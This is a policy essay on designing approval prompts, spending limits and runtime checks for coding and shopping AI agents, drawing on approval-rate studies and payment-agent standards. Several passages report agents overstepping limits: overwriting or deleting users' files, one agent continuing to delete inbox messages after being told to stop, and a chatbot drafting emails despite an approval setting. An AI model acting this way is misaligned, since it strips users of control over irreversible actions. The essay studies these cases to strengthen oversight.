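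In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Loosely worded standing authorisations can be misread in the same way.

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. But in August it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Most of Anthropic's other Claude apps were due to follow on some plans from late October. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

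### What a 93 per cent approval rate can mean

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention. If *h* is again the share of requests that are harmful, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate, then the overall approval rate is

*A* = (1 − *h*)*L* + *hU*.

Suppose that 5 per cent of requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses all of those and approves 98 per cent of the rest approves 93.1 per cent overall. A reviewer who approves 93 per cent of requests at random has nearly the same approval rate, but lets through 93 per cent of the harmful ones. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, and a rate of 93 per cent would mean that reviewers were refusing many harmless requests.

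The rate also leaves out approval requests that users have switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97 per cent, but also that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests bypassed, so the 97 per cent figure underrepresents the least patient users.

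Reading times would help to distinguish careful approvals from careless ones, provided they were broken down by risk. An experienced programmer can recognise a harmless command at a glance, so quick approval of a file search means little, but quick approval of a mass deletion would be worrying. It would help even more to know how many harmful requests people refused, and how often they later had to undo something they had approved.

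In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of the 107 programmers who answered questions about permissions said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully in general, while 20.6 per cent said they approved by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. If these answers are accurate, many of the quick approvals are a sensible way to save effort.

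Anthropic's figures also show that its users don't approve everything. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command.

### A dangerous command among the requests

Anthropic tested that directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 143 testers refused the command. The unsafe approval rate was therefore 86.4 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent when Yan asked people about each action in the laboratory. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

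Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers approved harmless requests. If they approved about 97 per cent, as ordinary users seem to, their approval rate was only about 11 percentage points higher for harmless requests than for harmful ones. The gap was 37 points with the plain prompt in the four-screen experiment, but harmful proposals were far more common there. Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use.

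This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93 per cent, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose files were at stake. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping.

The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline fits habituation, although the testers who answered that many requests may have differed from the others in their speed or way of working.

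A person checking alongside the classifier would have added little. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how common such harm is overall.

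### How habits change with experience

People let an agent act without their approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

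Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a safety check. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. People who disliked the product presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

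Watching an agent protects people only if they have time to intervene. A programmer can do so half an hour into a job, but a one-second payment finishes before anyone can stop it.

Code review records also suggest growing trust in agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

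Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than earned trust does, because the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments most. That may not follow, because better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, and the study didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

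Anthropic argues from its own data that a law requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an interest in saying this about its own product, but the planted-command test supports it. The argument is much weaker against a rule that covers only a few actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, a model classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. A rule limited to irreversible actions would rarely interrupt people, though it would miss harms such as an agent reading private files.

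### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when safeguards fail in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 identified a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

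Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, and a few cases involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, which even a careful user couldn't tell from the request.

The collection can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The 80 cases are 28 per cent of the reports, but a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed. If that share were typical of all the agents in the collection, automatic approval would appear in about as many reports even if it added hardly any risk. The comparison is very rough, since the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period. People who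 refuse a harmful command also have little reason to report it, so the collection leaves out most of the times a confirmation step worked.

Mistakes by deployed agents can do serious harm. Zhong and colleagues found some permanent loss in 40 per cent of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered the lost files.

### What people see when an agent asks

Approval requests are often uninformative by design. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the April 2026 public documentation of 21 widely used agents for coding, operating computers and business tasks. Fifteen could pause for approval while running, but the information in their requests varied considerably.

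| What the request shows | Example |
|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions; the default in Manus |
| The exact command | Claude Code, for commands |
| The command and why it might be risky | Gemini CLI, when it needs wider access |
| The proposed changes to a file | Claude Code, for edits |
| A plan of the work | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

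Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays came with the rarer kinds of approval, such as approval of a plan, while everyday requests to run one command usually showed only the command. The four-screen experiment suggests this difference matters.

Many products also offer an "always allow" button, but few prompt people to revoke those permissions. A permission that a programmer grants to save time one afternoon may still be active months later.

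The survey counts products rather than users, so it doesn't show which kind of request users see most often. Part of it is also already out of date. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but auto mode now leaves many of those decisions to a language model.

### From programmers to shoppers

None of the company data, surveys or incident reports discussed here gives approval rates for agents that shop or pay for consumers, the time shoppers spend on a confirmation, or the number of wrong purchases they catch. Software work made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, while e-commerce and finance each made up no more than a few per cent. The sample included agents trading cryptocurrency, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

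The most obvious difference between programmers and shoppers is that programmers' agents do more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Not all of those actions needed approval, but the Lisbon trip seemed to need only four questions in total. If the number of requests causes most of the inattention, shoppers should pay closer attention than programmers do.

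But the number of prompts can't fully explain people's inattention. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and the students in the app-permission study became careless while seeing fewer than five warnings a day. Asking less often may slow the decline in attention without making people attentive in the first place.

The details in a confirmation prompt may help shoppers more than they help programmers, since a wrong date is far easier to spot than the effect of a long command. But professional programmers are probably better at judging commands than most travellers are at judging fare conditions.

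Shoppers will probably also refuse more often, because people have opinions about hotels, which makes a proposed hotel more like one of Claude Code's plans than like a command. A shopping agent might therefore have an approval rate of 60 per cent. That would look reassuring beside 93 per cent, but most of the refusals could be about taste, and the provider would still need to know how many wrong bookings people approved.

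Programmers can also be a little careless with less risk, because they can test code before they use it and often restore an earlier version if it fails. A shopper who approves a non-refundable room can't get the money back, so shoppers have a reason to read more carefully, but each lapse also costs them more. Anthropic's test would be easy to repeat with shoppers. A provider could put a wrong date in one confirmation, record the shopper's answer and cancel the booking before any money moved.

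## Which design features a rule should require

A rule should require a question only where asking is likely to do more good than harm. That is the case when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the person stops a harmful action, and *L* is the loss if it goes ahead. On the right, *c* is the burden of asking, *f* is the chance that the person refuses a good action, and *B* is the value lost by refusing it. This is the earlier calculation of a question's average gain with new letters, where *d* is one minus the unsafe approval rate and *f* is one minus the legitimate approval rate.

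Suppose two actions in 1,000 are harmful. With the plain prompt in the four-screen experiment, people stopped 45 per cent of harmful proposals, refused 8.3 per cent of harmless ones and took 16.3 seconds per decision. At $30 an hour, that time costs about 14 cents. If refusing a harmless action costs $5, wrong refusals add an average of 41 cents per prompt. The prompt stops a harmful action in 0.002 × 0.45, or 0.0009, of cases, so it saves money only if a harmful action would cost more than $0.55 ÷ 0.0009, or about $610.

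The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the worked example | Loss above which the question pays |
|---|---|
| None | $610 |
| Repetition halves *d* | $1,220 |
| People refuse as rarely as in Anthropic's data (*d* = 13.6%, *f* = 3%) | $1,050 |
| The user can put right a wrong refusal at no cost (*B* = 0) | $150 |
| Software has flagged the action as suspicious (*p* = 5%) | $24 |

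Nobody has good figures for *p* in consumer shopping, so a regulator shouldn't write the $610 threshold into law. But the table suggests flagging suspicious actions and reducing the loss from wrong refusals as improvements, since each lowers the threshold far more than inattention raises it.

A question that states the combined consequence takes longer to answer than a plain one, but it can save time overall if the agent asks it rarely. Someone who answers 200 plain questions a day spends about 54 minutes, while five of the fuller questions, at 33.2 seconds each, take under three minutes. On the figures above, the fuller question is the better choice once the possible loss exceeds about $700.

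### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also drop an action without asking. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out this three-way choice for LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read people's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help. It did nothing below one threshold, acted above a higher one, and asked in between. Users could set both thresholds.

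The same reasoning gives the range of risk in which an agent should ask before making a $500 payment. If a good booking is worth $5 more to the user than no booking, the agent should pay without asking when the chance of harm is below about 0.24 per cent. It should ask between 0.24 and 1.6 per cent, and drop the proposal above that, because people would approve more than half of the harmful ones. With the combined-consequence screen, asking is best from about 0.26 to 3.2 per cent, so a better question is useful over a wider range of risk.

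Asking is also more disruptive when one person supervises several agents, because each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as a delivery deadline. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time the answer takes, so even a question that the agent withdraws adds a penalty. The paper shows that ranking questions individually can't always give the best order. In simulations, a method that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other cut the total penalty by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

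The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. But it suggests that a legal limit on questions per agent would do little to help someone with ten agents. The limit would have to apply across agents, perhaps through the phone or computer that displays their requests.

### Few triggers, set by loss and reversibility

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering five things before interrupting a user: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects outside systems or other people, what it costs, whether it is new for the agent, and how confident the agent is about what the user wants. Reversibility, reach and cost mostly affect *L*, while novelty and low confidence affect *p*. A law that used all five would require confirmation constantly, since almost every trip involves a new hotel and an outside system. The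 guide also says that purchases always warrant approval, but the formula doesn't justify requiring it for a $15 taxi.

A law can define a money limit and "not refundable" fairly precisely, but not an agent's confidence, and a provider could adjust a confidence score until the agent seldom had to ask. Whether the action departs from something the user has said, however, seems a firm enough test of *p* to include.

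*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a policy should define which actions count as high-impact and tie them to specific tools, so that the model doesn't guess from the wording of a request. Yan's tests of a language model that sorted 120 tools by their descriptions support this. When Yan used the model's labels to simulate a rule blocking one category of action, the rule let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category and stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11 per cent but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7 per cent. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult to classify, so the model might do better with ordinary ones.

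A rule should also require the software to enforce the confirmation step, not leave it to the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from a real inbox and continued when told to stop. Michael and Roesner found a milder case in mid-2026, when Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The exception did no harm because a draft is easy to delete, but the user wasn't notified of it and couldn't switch it off.

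The main objection to few triggers is that asking less often may not make people more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. People in that group were no better at blocking the unwanted actions than people who judged all 18. The study took participants only about 11 minutes, which left little time for habituation, but the result is still a reason not to expect too much from asking less often. The stronger reason for few triggers is that the burden of questions about small purchases outweighs the losses they prevent.

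A limit on single payments would also miss an agent that makes 40 unwanted purchases of $15 each. The limit should therefore apply to the total spent on a task or in a week.

### Approval bound to the exact action

Approval should cover only the action the user saw. Many European online payments already work this way, with each approval tied to a specific amount and payee. For a booking, approval should also cover the dates, the room and the cancellation terms. For an email, it should cover the attachment's contents as well as its name, so that the agent can't add a passport number after the user approves.

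*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends showing the reviewer the tool, file and recipient recorded by a separate monitor, and checking again if any of these change after the review. A request to confirm a hotel booking would then take its dates from the booking page rather than from the agent's own log.

Binding is hard to apply strictly to fares because they change by the minute. If a flight goes from £180 to £183 while the user is deciding, a strict rule requires the agent to ask again over £3, and frequent repeats would teach people to click through. A better rule lets the user approve a maximum price and requires the agent to ask again only if the price exceeds it or something else changes.

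Binding is probably the least controversial feature, because it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. However, a user can still approve the wrong thing.

### The consequence in the user's own terms

A request should put what the agent is about to do beside what the user asked for, as in "You asked for 4 to 6 July. This room is for 9 to 11 July, and you can't get a refund". In the four-screen experiment, people who saw the combined consequence answered 81.7 per cent of questions about the proposals correctly, compared with 57.1 per cent for those who saw the plain prompt. But people who saw the same facts in the chronological log answered 76.7 per cent correctly.

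*Designing for Doubt* similarly recommends that the agent get everything ready and then state exactly what it will do and change, instead of asking "are you sure?". If the instruction is incomplete, the agent should first ask for the missing details. For example, if a manager tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah and how much, because filling in a default would make that decision for the manager.

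People may trust a clear sentence even when it is wrong. The monitor in the four-screen study returns a verdict of "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and the study recommends showing such gaps to the reviewer. A rule could require the same of confirmation requests, with a line such as "I could not confirm whether breakfast is included". Providers would then be tempted to list every conceivable gap to protect themselves legally. Limiting the list to price, cancellation and matters in the user's instructions would help.

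### An answer that shows understanding

Users can click "Approve" without understanding what they are approving. Trials that asked surgical patients to repeat information back were only mildly encouraging, but software that asks users to do the same has an advantage over a busy surgeon because it can instantly check their answers against the facts.

The order of the screens matters. If the agent shows a booking for 9 July and then asks the user to type the date, the user can copy "9 July" without thinking. If it asks "What day do you want to leave?" before showing the booking, the user answers from memory, and the software can detect a mismatch even if the user would never have noticed it.

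The agent shouldn't ask for a date the user has already given. Software can check the booking against the original instruction and alert the user only if the dates differ. Typed answers are most useful for details the user left out of the instruction, such as whether the traveller accepts a non-refundable fare.

If typing an answer takes a user ten extra seconds, it costs about 8 cents at $30 an hour. If it also raised the share of harmful actions people stop by ten percentage points, without causing more wrong refusals, it would pay for itself when the possible loss exceeded about $420. Typing would still be harder for people with poor eyesight, limited literacy or a weak grasp of the language, so providers would need to offer speech or multiple choice as alternatives.

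### Refusal, silence and delay

Refusing should take no more steps than approving, and the two buttons should be equally prominent. LookOut let people decline by closing the message or saying "no", "not now" or "go away". The cookie-banner experiments also showed that a preset answer strongly affects what people choose. If regulators leave the button design to providers, those paid by commission are likely to make "Approve" more prominent.

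When refusing is easy, users will sometimes refuse wrongly. Wrong refusals make up three-quarters of the cost in the worked example, so they should be easy to correct. If a traveller refuses a hotel, the agent should keep the flights, the search results and the other hotels on its list, so that the traveller can change their mind in a few seconds. Users should also be able to revoke permissions they gave earlier. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not use the app to revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it.

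If the user doesn't reply, the agent shouldn't act. LookOut followed this rule, though it waited longer before apologising and disappearing when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. Waiting can cost the user money if a fare rises overnight or a bill goes unpaid while they are in hospital. For regular bills, a standing authorisation solves the problem better than treating silence as consent. For travel bookings, the agent can often reserve a seat or a refundable room while it waits. It can also carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

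One kind of delay disables the "Approve" button for a few seconds, and the evidence for it is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, in which forcing slower responses did not improve detection. A delay might still help with agents, because checking a booking isn't much like searching a picture and some security dialogs with enforced waits have done better, but a law shouldn't assume that it will.

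The other form is a hold after approval, for instance until the next morning, which gives the user time to reconsider calmly. Suppose a day's wait carries a 3 per cent chance of a $50 price rise, an average cost of $1.50. If waiting let people stop an extra 10 per cent of harmful actions, it would be worthwhile only for losses above $7,500. These figures are invented, but they suggest keeping holds for the largest actions, such as a transfer of savings to a new payee, since a hold would be a nuisance for nearly all travel bookings.

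### Regulating the result

A provider could adopt all of these features and still design a screen that people approve without thinking. It can test thousands of colours, phrases and timings, while a regulator might revise its rule only every few years. Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud* reproduces a 2017 summary in which the law professor Lauren Willis argues that firms can meticulously follow detailed enforcement orders about their websites and still deceive people.

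Willis's *Performance-Based Consumer Law* proposed an alternative in 2015, borrowed from pollution control. A law can require a factory to install a particular filter, or it can limit the factory's emissions and let the factory decide how to comply. Willis would apply the second approach to what customers understand. For example, a rule might require that at least 80 per cent of people who pay an overdraft fee know that the fee exists, and how much it is, when they decide on the payment that triggers it. Auditors would survey a random sample of customers who had just paid the fee. A bank that fell short might have to return some of the fees, while one that did well could wait longer for its next test.

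Where customers can't reasonably be expected to understand the subject well, Willis would test whether the product suits them. American regulators already do something similar before they allow a prescription medicine to be sold without a prescription. They check whether buyers choose it for the right condition and take it properly.

Confirmation steps are unusually easy to regulate in this way because a test can measure the decision itself. The deliberately wrong bookings suggested earlier, which the software blocks if the user approves them, could serve as decoys, and the share that users approved would be the unsafe approval rate. To estimate the legitimate approval rate, an auditor would look at proposals that matched all the user's instructions and ask some of the people who refused them why, since refusing a hotel as a matter of taste isn't an error.

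The decoys might also make people better at spotting real mistakes. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. Mixing 50 decoys into 250 real displays helped the students find more of the real Ts without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared among the decoys. Travellers who saw only decoys with wrong dates might therefore get better at checking dates but no better at noticing unwanted insurance.

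Not all the evidence favours decoys. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Providers should explain decoys at setup and keep them rare. One decoy for every 50 real questions would add about 2 per cent to the time people spend answering.

### Choosing a benchmark

A regulator would have to decide how well users must perform. Willis suggests several approaches, including weighing costs against benefits, comparing each firm with the market's median, and requiring performance close to what regulators achieve in a laboratory. None gives an obviously correct number. The US Food and Drug Administration has rejected medicines when 24 per cent of buyers chose them wrongly and accepted others when 5 per cent did, without explaining the figures.

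The threshold formula at least gives a minimum for the share of harmful proposals people must stop. With the worked example's other figures unchanged, a question before a $1,000 payment breaks even at 27.5 per cent, and one before a $2,000 payment at about 14 per cent. Willis's 80 per cent would be far more demanding, and even the best screen in the four-screen experiment fell short of it under favourable conditions. A sensible regulator would publish firms' results for a year before setting a benchmark.

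The benchmark must cover both approval rates, or a provider could pass by frightening its users into refusing everything.

### Gaming, auditors and small firms

An agent's provider could improve its test results by making decoys easy to spot. It could use absurd ones, such as a £9,000 hotel in the wrong country, or give them a slightly different layout that regular users would learn to recognise. Similarly, when American regulators first limited pollution at ground level, some firms built taller chimneys, which lowered the readings there without cutting the firms' emissions.

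For written tests of understanding, Willis recommends asking about practices the firm doesn't engage in and reversing some questions, so that people can't pass by always answering "yes". The equivalent for decoys is to have an auditor choose them from mistakes that agents have made and insert them through the same software as real proposals.

A provider could also raise its score more subtly by steering careless users towards full autonomy, where they would receive no confirmation questions and so would not be counted in the statistics. This would be a real risk under the EU's proposed three settings, so the published results should include the share of users who had switched off confirmations.

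Willis proposes that firms pay for accredited auditors who are assigned at random, because an auditor the firm picks has a reason to please it. American housing officials used a similar rotation for property appraisers until 1994. Outside auditors would also keep individual customers' results from the provider. A list of customers who approve nearly anything would be valuable to a firm that earns commissions.

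Small providers would find the testing expensive. Measuring an approval rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 decoys, however many users a firm has. A provider with a million users could show each one a decoy every few years, but one with 200 users would have to show each of them two for a single test. Willis suggests that regulators exempt small firms or pay for their tests, and use the results from large firms to improve the rules for the rest.

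Willis concedes that supervising auditors and enforcing results would probably also cost regulators more than writing and enforcing disclosure rules. The broader record of performance standards in consumer law is thin. In *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies*, Willis still prefers performance standards to remedies that have already failed, but acknowledges that we don't yet know how well they would work in competition law. A cautious regulator could begin with firms it has caught misleading people, such as Willis's example of a retailer that hid the extent of its tracking software on the seventy-fifth line of a disclosure. The authorities told the retailer exactly how to display the information in future, whereas Willis would have made it prove that users understood.

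### Fixed wording or a measured result

Fixed legal wording is easy for a two-person company to copy and quick for a court to check, and users who switch agents will find the same information in the same place. Willis wants to keep disclosure rules alongside performance standards, partly because standard formats are easier to understand.

Requiring the same confirmation box for every agent would invite habituation and keep the wording fixed even after evidence showed that it didn't work. Requiring a measured result gives the provider a reason to replace a screen that users have stopped reading, but the test detects the problem only after some people have lost money.

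The best compromise seems to be for the law to specify the parts that work even if no one reads the request carefully, such as what triggers it, how an approval is tied to a particular action, and how silence is treated. The law would also list the facts a request must contain but leave its wording and appearance to the provider. Large providers would have to show that their version works, while small ones could use a template published by the regulator.

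### A model rule for a trip-booking agent

For the agent that books the trip to Lisbon, such a rule might read:

1. The agent must obtain the user's approval before it (a) spends more than £500 in total on bookings for one trip that the user can't cancel free of charge, (b) sends an identity document or its number to anyone except the airline or hotel it is booking, or (c) takes an action that departs from the user's recorded instructions. The user may lower the limit in (a).
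2. Software that the agent's language model can't override must enforce clause 1.
3. The request must show the price, payee, dates and cancellation terms from the booking record, beside the user's own instructions on those points. It must state which of them the provider could not check.
4. If the instructions omit the dates or don't say whether a non-refundable booking is acceptable, the agent must ask the user before showing its proposal.
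5. Approval covers only the action shown, up to the price shown. Any other change requires a new approval.
6. Refusing must take no more steps than approving and must leave the rest of the plan intact.
7. If the user does not answer, the agent must not act.
8. For a non-refundable payment above £5,000, the agent must wait 12 hours after approval, unless the offer expires sooner.
9. A provider with more than 100,000 users must test its requests every year with decoys that an independent, randomly assigned auditor selects. It must publish both approval rates and the share of users who receive no requests.

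The £500 and £5,000 limits are starting points, which a regulator could adjust using the results under clause 9. Clause 1(c) is the hardest to enforce because software has to detect departures from instructions that people often word loosely.

Suppose the employee's flights cost £180 and are non-refundable, while the £420 hotel allows free cancellation. The agent can book both without asking, since only the £180 counts towards the limit. It can also give the airline the passport number. If the insurance box is already ticked, the agent must untick it or ask, because the employee never requested insurance. It must also ask before emailing colleagues an itinerary containing the passport number. An ordinary trip would therefore need no questions, rather than the four it first seemed to need.

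The drawback is that the software will sometimes book a wrong £180 flight because it didn't detect the mistake. An employee who wants to see every flight first can lower the limit to zero and answer a question for each non-refundable booking.

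## What regulators could require instead of a question

Under the model rule, the agent can book the wrong flight for £180 without asking anybody. A regulator that accepts that risk can still reduce the harm by requiring firms to check agents' actions automatically, limit what agents may spend, give users time to undo a purchase, or pay for agents' mistakes.

### Software that checks each action

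On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. Eight firms helped to develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the action itself:

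1. The software confirms which agent is acting and what it has authority to do.
2. It compares the proposed action with the firm's rules and risk limits.
3. It then executes the action, executes it and flags it for review, holds it until a person approves, or refuses it.
4. It records the proposal, the rules it applied and the outcome in a log that shows any tampering.

A firm can build these checks into the agent or, as Fintech News Singapore explains, install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer if the agent might misbehave, because it works without the agent's cooperation. But the gateway may receive only the request, not the conversation that led to it.

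SAFR is for financial firms, but the same four outcomes would suit the Lisbon trip. Software could let the agent pay a known airline £180, and let it book a refundable room at an unfamiliar hotel while flagging the booking. It could hold the booking of a £600 non-refundable room until the employee approves it, and block the agent from sending the passport number to a site the software can't identify.

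Users rarely have to do anything, and the few requests they get are more likely to deserve attention. Suppose two actions in 1,000 are harmful, and the software holds 89 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A person would see about 12 requests per 1,000 actions, and about one in seven would involve a harmful action, compared with one in 500 if the agent asked every time. People find rare problems hard to spot, so this filtering should help them catch harmful actions as well as save time.

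The 89 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, and results for shopping and banking could differ. Fintech News Singapore lists SAFR pilots in payments, wealth management and client engagement, but gives no error rates.

Automatic checks fail when the software lacks the relevant information. It can compare a price with a limit, but it can't tell that a hotel is too far from the client's office unless it has the address and a maximum distance. Flagging, like any later review, helps only if someone can still reverse the action.

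SAFR doesn't oblige any firm to install these checks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary papers from MAS became expectations. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS also issued guidelines in October under which financial institutions are accountable for the AI in their services, including AI from other companies.

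### Limits set in advance

An automatic check needs limits to enforce, and the user has to set some of them. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, wants an agent's instructions to specify what it may do and any limits and conditions. MAS is also developing a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank know whom an agent represents and what authority it has.

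Regulators could start with the authority that firms already give to people. Former MAS chief Ravi Menon asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Even equal boundaries might be too loose, because an agent can make far more trades than a manager under the same per-trade limit.

Consumer products are moving towards such limits. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for American subscribers to its Pro plan. For now, users review the items, total and card before every purchase, then approve it with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers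 for its decisions?*, welcomes such delegation, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a way to enforce such limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away would work roughly like this:

1. The employee approves a set of constraints, such as "hotel in Lisbon, at most £450", on a screen that ordinary code controls and a language model doesn't. A digital signature makes any later change detectable.
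2. The agent finds a room, and the seller returns a signed description of the exact order.
3. The agent signs its acceptance of that order with its own key.
4. The seller's software checks the order against the employee's constraints, and the firm that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Either can refuse.

The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute. AP2 recommends that a permission expire as soon as the task allows, and prohibits an agent from using it again unless the previous attempt failed. But the specification relies on the agent to follow the rule against reuse, so a faulty agent might still try to book two hotels with one permission. Payment firms would need to keep their own count of how many times each permission has been used.

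Mastercard has worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a companion system for proving what a user approved. Both companies have contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, hopes to prevent a patchwork of incompatible systems.

A signature proves what the user authorised but not that the agent chose well. Wagman gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and agrees to a fare without checked bags. Every payment is within the budget and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. A constraint on dates would have prevented the flight booking, but few people would think to write one about checked bags.

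### Whether a limit is another unread notice

With a standing authorisation, users may still approve a notice without reading it, only earlier. A new user may accept "This agent may spend up to £2,000 a month" just to finish setting up, much as most visitors submitted whatever choice a cookie banner had preset.

However, a limit, unlike a privacy notice, still works if the user hasn't read it. A £200 cap stops a £4,200 payment even if the user has forgotten the cap exists. American limits on credit card fees saved borrowers money in much the same way.

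The objection is therefore right about how people will choose limits but wrong about what limits do. If most people keep the preset figure, its size matters a great deal. Permission to spend £200 a week exposes the user to £10,400 of unwanted spending in a year if it never expires, but only £400 if it expires after two weeks. A regulator could require low caps and short expiry dates by default and let users loosen them. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules first let through more unwanted actions, which is a reason not to expect much from rules that users write themselves.

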